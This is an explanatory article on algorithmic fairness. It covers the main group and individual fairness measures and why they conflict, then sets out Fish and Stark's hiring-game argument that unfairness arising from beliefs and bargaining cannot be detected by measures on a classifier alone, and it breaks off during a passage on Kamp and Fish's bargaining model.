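# Why fairness measures on a classifier miss unfairness that comes from how employers, lenders and applicants respond to each other

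## What fairness measures on a classifier compare, and what they hold fixed

Algorithmic fairness is the study, mostly in computer science and statistics, of whether rules for making decisions about people treat them fairly. Such a rule, called a classifier, scoring rule or decision rule, maps what a decision-maker knows about a person to a decision or an offer. An employer who looks at CVs and test scores and hires everyone above some cut-off is using a classifier, whether software or a manager does the scoring. A bank also uses one when it estimates applicants' chances of repayment from their income and credit history and lends to everyone above, say, 90%.

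The study of fairness measures is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once. The modern debate grew rapidly in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

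Researchers have since proposed many more measures. Most compare what a rule does to different groups or individuals while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Fish and Stark (2022) argue in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* that some unfairness is a property of the whole system in which employers and applicants deal with each other, so no measure defined on the classifier alone can capture it.

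### Four comparisons between groups

Suppose every job applicant is either qualified or not, and the rule either accepts or rejects them. In lending, "qualified" means the person would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified.

Demographic parity holds when the classifier accepts each group at the same rate. US employment law has a rough version of it, the four-fifths rule. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this rule as treating a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

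Equal opportunity holds when the rule accepts qualified people at the same rate in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a stricter condition, equal error rates (which they call equalized odds), which also requires the rule to accept unqualified people at the same rate in each group. Predictive parity holds when the people the rule accepts are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group.

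Suppose 100 people apply from group A, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 are. A rule accepts 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified applicants in both groups. It therefore accepts 40 qualified and 5 unqualified people from A, and 16 qualified and 8 unqualified people from B.

| Measure | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share accepted | 45% | 24% | No |
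| Equal opportunity | Share of the qualified accepted | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equal error rates | Shares of the qualified and of the unqualified accepted | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share of the accepted who are qualified | 89% | 67% | No |

Group B's acceptance rate is 53% of group A's, well short of four-fifths. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) connects different answers about whether such a rule is unfair to different points of view. A qualified applicant from B can observe that she had the same chance of being accepted as a qualified applicant from A, which is the comparison behind equal error rates. The employer sees only the people it hired, and finds that a third of its hires from B cannot do the job, compared with a ninth of those from A. Demographic parity appeals to people who distrust the label "qualified",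 either because it was measured badly or because an earlier injustice produced the gap in base rates.

Hardt and colleagues raise two complaints against demographic parity. An employer could satisfy it by picking 24 qualified people from A and 24 people at random from B, about five of them qualified. An employer who could identify the qualified without error, and hired exactly those people, would violate it because 50% of A and 20% of B would be hired.

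### Why the measures conflict

The failure of predictive parity in the example is not a flaw in that particular rule. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that ties the quantities together. Write *p* for the base rate and *V* for the share of accepted people who are qualified. Then, within any group:

share of unqualified accepted = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × share of qualified accepted

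The identity follows from counting. For every qualified person accepted, the rule accepts (1 − *V*)/*V* unqualified people. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is the ratio of qualified to unqualified people in the group, and it converts a share of the qualified into a share of the unqualified. Group A gives 1 × 1/8 × 80%, which is 10%. Group B gives 1/4 × 1/2 × 80%, also 10%. If *V* and the share of qualified people accepted are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the share of unqualified people accepted must differ. Equal error rates and predictive parity therefore conflict whenever base rates differ, unless the rule makes no false acceptances or, uselessly, accepts nobody who is qualified.

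To raise the share of B's accepted applicants who are qualified from 67% to 89%, while still accepting 16 of the group's 20 qualified applicants, the employer must cut the number of unqualified people it accepts from 8 to 2. An unqualified applicant then has a 10% chance of being accepted in group A and a 2.5% chance in group B. COMPAS had the same problem. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score whose high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

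Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion theorem for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set three conditions: a score of, say, 70% must mean a 70% chance of being positive in each group, truly positive cases must have the same average score in each group, and so must truly negative cases. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. A score that comes close to meeting all three must come close to one of those two situations.

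Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates. When error rates are equal, the gap in acceptance rates between groups is the gap in base rates times the difference between qualified and unqualified people's chances of acceptance. Here that is 30 points × 0.7, which gives the 21 points between 45% and 24%. The gap closes only if base rates are equal, a condition that *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also identifies, or if the rule accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

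*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) quantifies how much unfairness must remain when scores are accurate on average over the whole population. For such scores, a weighted sum of the departures from equal treatment equals the score's mean squared error times a term for how unevenly the groups divide between the qualified and the unqualified. The paper calls this the total unfairness budget. In the hiring example, the groups have equal error rates, so the whole budget falls on differences in how likely a hired or rejected applicant is to be qualified. The groups differ among the rejected too, where 10 of A's 55 applicants were qualified, against 4 of B's 76. A more accurate test would shrink the whole budget, whereas a fairness adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only redistributes it.

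All of these results assume fixed base rates. Penn and Patty (2026) show in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that the conflict can disappear once people change their behaviour in response to the rule.

### Comparing individuals

Group averages can hide much arbitrary treatment, and two further measures apply to individuals. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. It requires a metric, *d*(*x*, *y*), that measures how different persons *x* and *y* are for the task in question. The decision rule gives each person a probability of acceptance, and the probabilities for *x* and *y* may differ by no more than *d*(*x*, *y*). If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other must have between 65% and 75%. A hard cut-off breaks this condition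 because applicants just above and just below it may be almost identical, yet have chances of 100% and zero.

The approach depends on the metric, and Dwork and colleagues concede that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of the scheme. They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They also call their work "decidedly 'local'" because it concerns one decision-maker's allocation, and they grant that local solutions do not generally produce a just whole.

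Counterfactual fairness compares the decision a person receives with the one she would have received if her protected trait, such as race or sex, had been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines the decision as fair to her if the two are the same. Changing the trait can change other features too. If a female loan applicant had been a man, her income might have been different because of prejudice in the job market. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) works through this complication. The analyst therefore needs a causal model of how the trait affects everything else. With that model, the analyst infers the applicant's underlying characteristics from the record, switches the trait, recomputes the features that depend on it, and applies the decision rule again.

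Kusner and colleagues illustrate the point with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour will overcharge that group, even if it never looks at race.

A lender with equal error rates can also be counterfactually unfair. If a lender predicted default perfectly, its error rates would be zero for both groups. But if prejudiced employers turned away one group and so caused some of its members to default, the lender's decisions would be counterfactually unfair, because some of the applicants it rejected would have had jobs, and repaid, had they belonged to the other group. Of the measures described so far, counterfactual fairness comes closest to taking account of other people's conduct. However, it represents the employers' prejudice as a causal effect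 of group on employment that stays fixed when the lender changes its rule, so it leaves out any change in what employers do in response.

### What the measures take as given

Hardt and colleagues call a measure oblivious if it depends only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group. All four group measures are oblivious. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can produce identical statistics through different causes and call for different judgments of fairness, yet no oblivious test can distinguish them. Adding more criteria does not solve this. Smola and Smola proved that if the data of two groups differ at all, a rule can pass any finite list of criteria and still fail another. Even under this strict standard, which treats any difference between the groups' data as a possible source of unfairness, the extra criteria are still comparisons on one fixed population.

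At least five things are fixed in that population, and the individual measures hold them fixed as well.

Who applies is the most visible thing these measures hold fixed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that lenders choose whom to target with offers, and that some discriminate before anyone applies. Suppose the employer's advertisement fails to reach half of the qualified people in group B and half of the unqualified. Fifty people from the group now apply, ten of them qualified, and the rule accepts eight of those ten and four of the others. Every percentage for group B in the table stays the same, but the group gets 12 jobs instead of 24.

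Fairness measures also hold the applicants' features fixed. They use test scores and CVs as submitted, whether or not some applicants paid for coaching or took the test three times and sent in the best result.

The measures also hold fixed who is qualified. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, consider this the main difference between computer scientists' work on fairness and economists' work on statistical discrimination, which means using a person's group to infer a trait that can't be observed directly. Economists often assume that people choose whether to acquire skills, based partly on whether they expect anyone to reward them for it.

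Fairness measures also hold fixed what a decision is worth to the person, usually by leaving it out. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) criticises the common assumption that acceptance is always good for the applicant, since a loan harms someone who will default on it. The same decision can also matter more to one person than to another. Mitchell and colleagues contrast a refused loan for education with a refused loan for a holiday home. The value of a job offer also depends on the wage and the applicant's other options.

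A fairness measure on one bank's lending rule has the same value whether the applicants the bank rejects can apply to ten other banks or to none.

An auditor who wants to know how last year's rule treated last year's applicants is right to hold those applicants fixed, because nothing about them can change any more. Holding applicants fixed becomes a problem when someone uses the same measure to choose next year's rule or to declare a labour market fair.

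### Best response, equilibrium and outside option

An analysis that lets those five things change must describe people who take each other into account when they act. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, provides three useful terms, which can be explained with the example of a second-hand bicycle.

A woman wants to sell her bicycle to a neighbour. The local shop would pay her 60 dollars for it and would sell him a similar one for 100. These are their outside options, what each would get if the negotiation failed. She will not take less than 60 and he will not pay more than 100, but any price in between leaves both at least as well off as going to the shop.

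If he expects her to refuse anything under 80, then offering exactly 80 is his best response, the action that serves him best given what he expects her to do. She would refuse a lower offer, leaving him to buy from the shop, and a higher offer would waste money. If she expects him to pay no more than 80, her best response is to hold out for 80, since asking for more would lose the sale and accepting less would give money away. A sale at 80 is therefore an equilibrium, a state in which each party's action is a best response, so neither gains by changing alone. Fish and Stark state the standard notion as two conditions: each party does the best it can according to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct.

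A sale at 65 or 95 dollars is also an equilibrium if both of them expect that price. If the shop stops buying used bicycles and she has no other buyer, her outside option is worth nothing, and prices of 20 or 30 dollars also become equilibria, even though the bicycle and the two people are the same.

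## A hiring game in which the same wage offers are fair in one case and unfair in another

The two neighbours could agree on many prices for the bicycle, because the price depended on what each expected of the other. Fish and Stark base their case against existing fairness measures on a similar wage negotiation. They imagine two equally qualified people who apply for the same job, perhaps at different times. In one case, both the firm and the applicant believe she has little chance of finding other work, or could find it only at lower pay, so the firm offers a low wage and she takes it. In the other, both believe the applicant has many options, and the firm quickly makes a good offer.

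The hiring game is a thought experiment. Fish and Stark concede that it would be extremely difficult to find two real cases that differ only in what people believe.

### An older claim about time and a stronger claim about definitions

Researchers already knew that a classifier can satisfy a fairness measure and still have bad consequences later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends to two groups with different credit scores. A borrower's score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. Suppose, for illustration, that repaying adds 50 points and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If the bank earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default, it profits only from borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 80%. A bank that only maximizes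 profit therefore lends to nobody whose score would fall on average.

A demographic parity rule can change that. If few members of the lower-scoring group have an 80% chance of repaying, the bank may have to lend further down the scale to lend to the same share of each group. Loans to people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying lose the bank money but help the borrowers. If the bank makes enough loans to people below 67%, the group's average score ends up lower than if the bank had lent to none of its members. Liu and colleagues showed that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the groups' scores and on the gains and losses from lending. A survey of the work that followed, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), concludes that static, one-shot approaches do not adequately capture unfairness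 over long periods.

Fish and Stark argue that no definition of fairness can be a function of the classifier alone, because the same classifier, applied to the same people, can be part of an unfair outcome or of an unobjectionable one. This goes further than the bank example, where fairness could still be a property of the classifier and the bank would only have to check its rule again after the population changed. Fish and Stark's example involves no passage of time, so checking the rule more often would not help.

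### The game

A firm has a post to fill and a candidate needs a job. Each starts at −1, which represents the harm of an empty post or of having no work. The firm offers a wage *g* (salary and benefits) between 0 and 3, and the candidate accepts or refuses. If she accepts, she gets *g* − 1 and the firm gets 2 − *g*.

One way to interpret these numbers is that her work is worth 3 units. The firm pays her *g* and keeps the rest, and each side's payoff is what it gets minus the 1 unit it needed. The two payoffs always add up to 1, which is the surplus they bargain over. The candidate breaks even at a wage of 1, the firm breaks even at 2, and they split the surplus equally at 1.5.

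If she refuses, she takes a job elsewhere at her outside wage, and the firm hires someone else at its replacement wage. The same formulas give their payoffs. She gets her outside wage minus 1, and the firm gets 2 minus its replacement wage, so a high replacement wage is bad for the firm. Fish and Stark treat the rest of the market as fixed and do not model why other firms pay what they pay.

The classifier in this game is the firm's rule for turning a candidate's features into a wage offer. The firm applies it to many candidates and plays a separate game with each. Every candidate would produce the same surplus, so differences in ability cannot explain differences in pay.

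### Beliefs that nobody tests

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard kind, each party's beliefs must be correct even about situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) relaxes this requirement. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each party still responds best to its beliefs, but those beliefs have to be correct only about what happens when everyone follows the equilibrium, so nobody ever observes anything that contradicts their beliefs, however often the situation recurs.

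A commuter who always takes the motorway because he believes the back road is always jammed may be in this position. If the back road is in fact clear, he won't learn this from his daily drive. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) traces a well-known warning in macroeconomics to untested beliefs like his. The warning is that patterns observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy.

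In the hiring game, the rest of the market corresponds to the back road. If the candidate accepts the firm's offer, neither of them finds out what would have happened otherwise. Fish and Stark's first result, Proposition 3.1, gives conditions under which a wage of any size can persist for this reason. Suppose the firm believes that her outside wage is *w* and that a replacement would cost it at least *w*, while she believes she could earn at most *w* elsewhere. Then the firm offering exactly *w* and the candidate accepting is a self-confirming equilibrium.

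The firm expects the candidate to refuse any offer below *w*, which would leave it paying someone else at least *w*, and offering more than *w* would waste money. She expects nothing better than *w* elsewhere, so she accepts. This reasoning doesn't depend on the true outside and replacement wages, so every possible list of offers is a self-confirming equilibrium under some set of beliefs. This holds, for example, if both sides believe that each candidate's outside wage equals the firm's offer to her, and the firm believes that a replacement would cost 3.

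In Proposition 3.2, both sides know the truth, and the replacement wage is no higher than the applicant's outside wage. She now accepts only offers of at least her outside wage. The firm has no reason to offer more than its replacement wage, and any offer up to that amount gives it the same payoff, so a very low offer is still a best response. Since all beliefs are correct, this is also a Nash equilibrium.

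Now let the firm offer 0.5, and let the true outside wage and the true replacement wage both be 1.5.

| | Both believe she could earn only 0.5 elsewhere | Both know she could earn 1.5 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's offer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Candidate's response | Accepts | Refuses |
| Wage she ends up with | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Candidate's payoff | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Firm's payoff | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The firm, the candidate, the offer and the true state of the market are the same in both columns. Proposition 3.1 still applies if the firm knows that a replacement would cost 1.5, so the firm does not have to be wrong about its own position. Fish and Stark judge the outcome in the left-hand column unfair and see no reason, within the game, to call the right-hand one unfair. Any measure computed from the classifier has the same value in both columns, even with added data on who applied and who is qualified,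 because those are the same too.

Even a small loss from going to the market can change the right-hand column. Suppose the time and trouble involved lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. The candidate would then accept 1.4, and the firm would prefer to pay her that, because it would get 0.6 by hiring her and only 0.4 by hiring someone else. It would stop offering 0.5, and the classifiers in the two columns would no longer be the same. The example still works if the replacement wage is far enough below her outside wage. If the replacement wage is 1.2, the firm gets 0.7 by letting her go and 0.6 by paying her 1.4, so an offer of 0.5 that she refuses is still as good for the firm as any other. Fish and Stark's illustration also has a replacement wage below the outside wage.

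They also conclude that it is hard to put all the blame for the low wage on the firm, given that the same offers are harmless in the other case. This is less convincing, because the firm's expectations differ between the two cases. In the left-hand column it offers 0.5 expecting the candidate to accept, and in the right-hand column it knows that she will refuse. Anyone who thinks that intentions matter can point to that difference, although it is not visible in the classifier.

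### Blatant unfairness

Fish and Stark define only an extreme kind of unfairness, not fairness itself. Researchers on data privacy have similarly defined blatant violations of privacy without first settling what privacy is. An equilibrium between two parties is blatantly unfair to one of them if that party's payoff is zero or less and both parties have positive payoffs in another equilibrium.

Accepting 0.5 meets both conditions. The candidate's payoff is −0.5, and in another self-confirming equilibrium the firm offers 1.5, she accepts, and each gets 0.5.

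Requiring that a better equilibrium exist excludes losses that the two could not have avoided, for instance because there was no surplus to share. When a better equilibrium exists, self-interested parties could have settled on it, so the loss comes from how they deal with each other. Requiring a positive payoff sets a standard that does not depend on how anyone else fares. Fish and Stark are motivated by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, which concerns whether people relate to one another as equals.

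The definition does not require the candidate to be qualified by anyone's standard or to belong to a protected group, so an auditor applying it might not need data on race or sex. She would need to know both parties' payoffs and what other equilibria were possible, which is much harder to find out.

She would also need to know where to set zero, the line between acceptable and unacceptable payoffs. Fish and Stark assume that this line exists and that both parties agree on where it is. Without that assumption, an employer could count the salary itself as the candidate's payoff, and since no salary is negative, the offer would no longer count as unfair. A fixed line also makes the definition coarse. A candidate who accepts a wage of 1.01 gets a payoff of 0.01 while the firm gets 0.99, and this is not blatantly unfair. The firm would have a complaint at wages above 2, but Fish and Stark leave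 that case aside because it is less clear that a firm counts as a moral agent.

They acknowledge that there can be no "hard evidence" that the low-wage relationship is unfair. Their argument only requires readers to agree that something is wrong in the left-hand column, which they can do without accepting Anderson's theory. A reader who thinks any voluntary bargain is fair might disagree, but even on that view the candidate's consent looks weak, since she accepted only because she was wrong about her alternatives.

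### Why a low offer to everyone satisfies the standard measures

Suppose the firm offers 0.5 to every candidate. Each group receives the same offers, so demographic parity holds. Within each group, qualified and unqualified people both receive 0.5, so the condition behind equal error rates holds as well. Similar people get similar offers, which satisfies individual fairness. No candidate's offer would change if her race or sex were different, which satisfies counterfactual fairness. All these measures compare how the firm treats different people, so they can't detect unfairness when the firm treats everybody equally badly.

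Predictive parity is harder to satisfy, because if everyone gets 0.5, the share of qualified people among the recipients is the group's base rate, and base rates usually differ. Fish and Stark avoid this problem by having the firm make different offers to qualified and unqualified people, for instance 0.5 and 0.4. The offer then reveals whether someone is qualified, so knowing her group adds no information, and all the offers are still low.

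Proposition 3.4 extends the point beyond wages to any two-party game of complete information (one whose rules and payoffs both sides know) that has a blatantly unfair equilibrium. For each of the standard measures, under some technical conditions, there is a classifier that satisfies the measure and plays its part in that equilibrium with at least one person.

Fish and Stark admit that this result is not difficult. They pick one person to receive the unfair offer, then give everyone else whatever offers the measure requires. Those other offers need not be in the firm's interest, so a real firm might never use such a classifier. The method for predictive parity also assumes that the firm knows exactly who is qualified, which no employer does. The proposition therefore shows that a classifier can satisfy these measures and still be blatantly unfair to someone, but not how often that happens.

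Corollary 3.5 avoids most of these problems by returning to the hiring game. By Proposition 3.1, the same low offer can be an equilibrium with every candidate, so the firm has no reason to change it for anyone. Fish and Stark use an offer of 0, which gives each candidate a payoff of −1, though a constant offer of 1.5 would also be an equilibrium. All candidates produce the same surplus, so they count as equally qualified, and even predictive parity holds without any special construction. A single classifier therefore satisfies all the measures at once.

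The corollary also covers the two kinds of discrimination economists most often distinguish. Taste-based discrimination comes from an employer's dislike of a group. Fish and Stark rule it out if the causal model has no direct link from the protected trait to the decision, and there is no such link when the offer is constant. Statistical discrimination requires a real difference in average output between groups, but everyone in this game produces the same amount.

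The firm would also pass the Becker test, since it holds everyone to the same standard. The test compares the least productive worker a firm hires from each group, because a firm that sets a higher standard for one group will turn away people it would have hired if they belonged to the other.

Fish and Stark's corollary, which finds discrimination even when nobody gets less than anybody else, has force only for readers who think that a person can be treated unfairly regardless of how others fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative accounts of fairness, which require treating like cases alike, from non-comparative ones. On a purely comparative account, a firm that underpays everyone equally may be greedy or exploitative but is not unfair. Fish and Stark's broader claim does not depend on rejecting that account, as an example with two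 groups will show.

### Many candidates and few jobs

In the game so far, the firm gains from every person it hires, so it never has to choose between them. Fish and Stark extend the analysis to a firm that makes offers to all its candidates at once. Each candidate then separately accepts or refuses. The low-wage equilibria reappear, one for each candidate.

With more than two players, the definition needs a condition to protect the other players. An equilibrium is blatantly unfair to a candidate if her payoff is zero or less and there is another equilibrium in which it is positive, while everyone else either does at least as well as before or still has a positive payoff. Raising one candidate's wage from 0.5 to 1.5 meets this condition, because the firm's gain from employing her falls from 1.5 to 0.5 but stays positive, and the other candidates' payoffs don't change.

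Proposition 3.4 does not carry over to this setting. Once all the candidates belong to one game, the whole list of offers has to form an equilibrium, so Fish and Stark can no longer choose the remaining offers freely. There may be no equilibrium that satisfies a given group measure.

Jobs may also be scarce. Suppose ten people apply to a firm with four posts, each paying 1.5, and there is no other employer. Whichever four the firm chooses, the result is not blatantly unfair to the other six, because the firm can give one of them a job only by taking it from someone else who also has nowhere to go. Fish and Stark call this kind of monopoly the "natural" setting for group measures of fairness. If all four jobs go to members of one group, the outcome violates demographic parity, so the standard measures detect something here that the definition of blatant unfairness misses. Fish and Stark add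 that the better response to such a monopoly may be a policy that changes the setting.

They show that blatant unfairness becomes possible again with several firms, using an example of ten candidates and ten firms with one post each. But that example also has a job for everyone. If ten candidates faced four firms with one post each, six would still go without a job, and the same reasoning would apply. The exception therefore depends more on the shortage of jobs than on there being only one employer. The exception also concerns only who gets a job, because the example fixes the wage at 1.5, which rules out low pay.

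### Comparing the wages people receive

The two columns of the table have the same offers, but the candidate ends up with 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other, so anyone who looks at wages received can tell them apart.

The difference matters most when two groups hold different beliefs. Suppose that members of group A know they could earn 1.5 elsewhere, while members of group B believe they could earn only 0.5. The firm knows what each group believes but wrongly agrees with group B, so it offers everyone 0.5. Members of A refuse and earn 1.5 at other firms, while members of B accept. Each result is an equilibrium under one of the two propositions. The offers satisfy demographic parity, yet group B earns a third of what group A earns for equally valuable work. This difference between the groups is objectionable on a comparative account of fairness, but no measure on the firm's offers detects it.

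An auditor with data from the whole market could detect the unfairness by comparing the two groups' average wages. The firm's own payroll would not be enough, because nobody from group A works there. If both groups held the mistaken belief, everyone would earn 0.5 and the comparison would show no gap. The auditor would then need an absolute standard, such as whether people's wages cover their needs.

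Some simulation evidence suggests that measuring outcomes can work better than measuring decisions when people react to a classifier. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator in which borrowers gain wealth when they repay a loan and apply less often if the lender keeps rejecting their group. They trained automated lenders to earn profits under different fairness goals. Lenders with an equal opportunity goal met it early, and then behaved like ordinary profit-seekers because the goal no longer affected them. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the goal was equal average wealth, nearly everyone received a loan, and one version closed the wealth gap while keeping two-thirds of the maximum profit.

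However, the simulator favours generous lending, because a borrower who defaults loses nothing. In Liu and colleagues' model, a default lowers the borrower's score, which is how well-meant lending can do harm. The comparison between measures is still informative because both lenders faced the same rules, but equalising wealth might have a smaller advantage if defaults harmed borrowers.

Fish and Stark concede that a welfare-based approach would also handle their example. If a regulator required the smaller share of the surplus to be as large as possible, the firm would have to pay 1.5, and the outcome would not be blatantly unfair. They reply that their reasons are different. They think welfare measures share the faults Anderson finds in theories that focus on distribution, because they neglect workers' social standing and give paternalistic power to whoever does the measuring. They expect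 the two approaches to diverge in more complicated settings, where people disagree about each other's payoffs or are unsure of their own goals, but they leave this question open. They also grant that they have not completed a formal model of relational equality.

A minimum wage poses a different problem for Fish and Stark's position. If the firm may not offer less than 1.1, every candidate who accepts an offer gains at least 0.1. The rule prevents candidates from accepting blatantly unfair wages, even though whether a classifier complies depends on the classifier alone. It does not refute their claim about definitions, because it would also forbid the harmless offer of 0.5 that a well-informed candidate refuses, so it cannot distinguish the two columns. But a regulator who wants to stop underpayment may not need that distinction. Fish and Stark suggest that small changes to existing measures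 are unlikely to help. That is plausible for measures that compare people with each other, but a minimum wage does not compare people.

### How long a false belief can last

Fish and Stark acknowledge that the moral judgments their definition produces depend heavily on the choice of equilibrium concept. In the left-hand column of the worked example, a candidate accepts 0.5 when she could earn 1.5. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since she would do better by refusing. If only Nash equilibria counted, the definition would not apply to that column.

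Now suppose that the low expectations are correct, so that her outside wage and the firm's replacement wage really are 0.5. Accepting 0.5 is then a Nash equilibrium, and her payoff is again −0.5. No Nash equilibrium is better for her, because the firm can always secure 1.5 by letting her go, which leaves her with at most −0.5. The low wage is therefore not blatantly unfair when judged by Nash equilibria, but it is when judged by self-confirming equilibria, because in one of these the firm mistakenly believes that she could earn 1.5 elsewhere and that a replacement would cost as much, so it pays her 1.5 and never finds out that it is wrong.

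Fish and Stark note the odd consequence that it can be blatantly unfair for a firm to have correct beliefs. They answer that calling the low wage unfair does not make the wage based on a delusion fair, and that the remedy might be to change conditions in the market. They also reply that anyone who studies relationships has to choose an equilibrium concept. A person's standing depends partly on how the other party would react if she tried to change the terms, and an equilibrium concept specifies those reactions. They chose self-confirming equilibrium because it gives beliefs a central role, and they recommend that others investigate the alternatives.

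Such beliefs may also not last. The 2005 draft of *Superstition and Rational Learning* examines which false beliefs survive when people learn from experience. If a society teaches its young that lightning strikes criminals, patient and rational young people will experiment by committing a few crimes, and most will discover that crime doesn't make lightning any likelier to strike them. The Babylonian Code of Hammurabi relied on a more durable superstition. Someone accused of a crime had to leap into the river, which supposedly drowned the guilty and spared the innocent. A would-be accuser could test this only by making a false accusation, and in the paper's model he gets the chance only after a crime has occurred. Since the law kept crime rare, he would seldom be able to use what he learned, so he had little reason to experiment. In general, patient learners tend to discover errors that a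 single departure from their usual behaviour would expose, but errors that take two or more departures to expose can persist.

Patient learners correct mistakes like the candidate's. She could discover hers by refusing one offer. If she negotiated often and cared enough about future wages, she would probably do so eventually and find that other firms pay 1.5.

But the result depends on patience and many chances to learn. According to the same paper, people who care only about their immediate payoff can hold a wide range of false beliefs indefinitely. Fish and Stark's game is played only once, and a candidate who urgently needs work is more like the impatient learner than the patient one. She may also expect to be worse off if she refuses the low wage than if she accepts it.

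Fish and Stark describe another way a low expectation could last. If every firm believes that a candidate has no alternative, every firm will offer her a low wage, so her outside wage will be low. If she refused one offer, she would find that the others were low too, as she had feared. This goes beyond their formal model, which treats the rest of the market as fixed and does not include how other firms set their wages.

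In 1999, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine proposed a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium, in which people use what they know about others' payoffs to predict how they would behave in situations that have not arisen. This version does not restrict beliefs about the market in Fish and Stark's game, because the market there has no payoffs. If the model included rival firms with payoffs, a candidate who knew that they would gain by hiring her at any wage below 2 would have some reason to doubt that they would all pay 0.5 or less. But she could not rule this out, since a rival that expects her to accept 0.5 has no reason to offer more.

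Fish later addressed the reliance on false beliefs in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024). In that paper, equally able candidates can receive unequal wages under a stronger notion of equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy at any stage of the negotiation.

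## Unequal pay for equally able candidates through bargaining

In Fish and Stark's hiring game, a candidate who accepts 0.5 when she could earn 1.5 elsewhere is wrong about the market, and better information would solve her problem. Kamp and Fish found that unfair pay can persist without any such mistake. In their model, all candidates are equally able, all firms are alike and everyone's expectations are correct, but some candidates can still get far less than others.

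### A market of equals

In each period, firms and candidates without a partner meet at random. Each pair bargains over how to divide a surplus of 1, the value they gain if the candidate takes the job. Each side is equally likely to make the first proposal. If the other side accepts, both leave the market and an identical firm and candidate take their places. If the other side refuses, either of them may leave to look for a new partner. If neither does, they swap roles and bargain for another round.

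Each extra round of bargaining multiplies the value of what each side gets by a discount factor, δ, which is less than 1. If δ is 0.9, a share of 0.5 agreed one round later is worth 0.45.

Kamp and Fish describe a second number, τ, as the cost of returning to the market, but in their proofs it is the fraction of the usual payoff that a party keeps after walking away, so a lower τ means a larger loss. If τ is 0.2 and a candidate usually gets half the surplus, her outside option is a tenth of the surplus. Unlike in Fish and Stark's game, her outside option here depends on how the other firms treat candidates like her.

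Two candidates are of the same type if they bargain in the same way, and types differ in nothing else. Every strategy has a base state and a threat state. In the base state, both sides propose and accept a customary split. If the proposer asks for more than the customary share, the negotiation moves to the threat state, where the next proposer claims nearly everything.

Kamp and Fish require the strategies to form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that each party's strategy is a best response from every point the negotiation could reach, including points it never does reach. Nobody can therefore rely on a threat they would not want to carry out. Suppose the woman selling her bicycle threatens to throw it in a canal unless her neighbour pays 99 dollars. If he believes her, he does best to pay, and she never has to carry out the threat. But if he refused, she would rather take the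 shop's 60 dollars than destroy the bicycle, so her threat is not credible and a subgame perfect equilibrium cannot include it.

### How one candidate gets 0.7 and another gets 0.2

Suppose there are two types of candidate, and a firm meets type 1 with probability *p* and type 2 otherwise. Write *w*₁ and *w*₂ for the shares of the surplus that the firm keeps with each type. According to Theorem 1, a subgame perfect equilibrium with these shares exists if four conditions hold:

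- τ ≤ δ²/(1 + δ)
- *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both at most (1 + δ − 2τ) / (2(1 − τ))
- *w*₁ ≥ (1 − δ + 2τ(1 − *p*)*w*₂) / (2(1 − τ*p*))
- *w*₂ ≥ (1 − δ + 2τ*pw*₁) / (2(1 − τ(1 − *p*)))

The first condition keeps outside options low enough for the threats to work. The second sets a minimum share for a candidate, and the last two set minimum shares for the firm. The firm's minimum share with one type rises with its share from the other, because a firm that gets a larger share from type 2 candidates loses less by walking away from a type 1 candidate.

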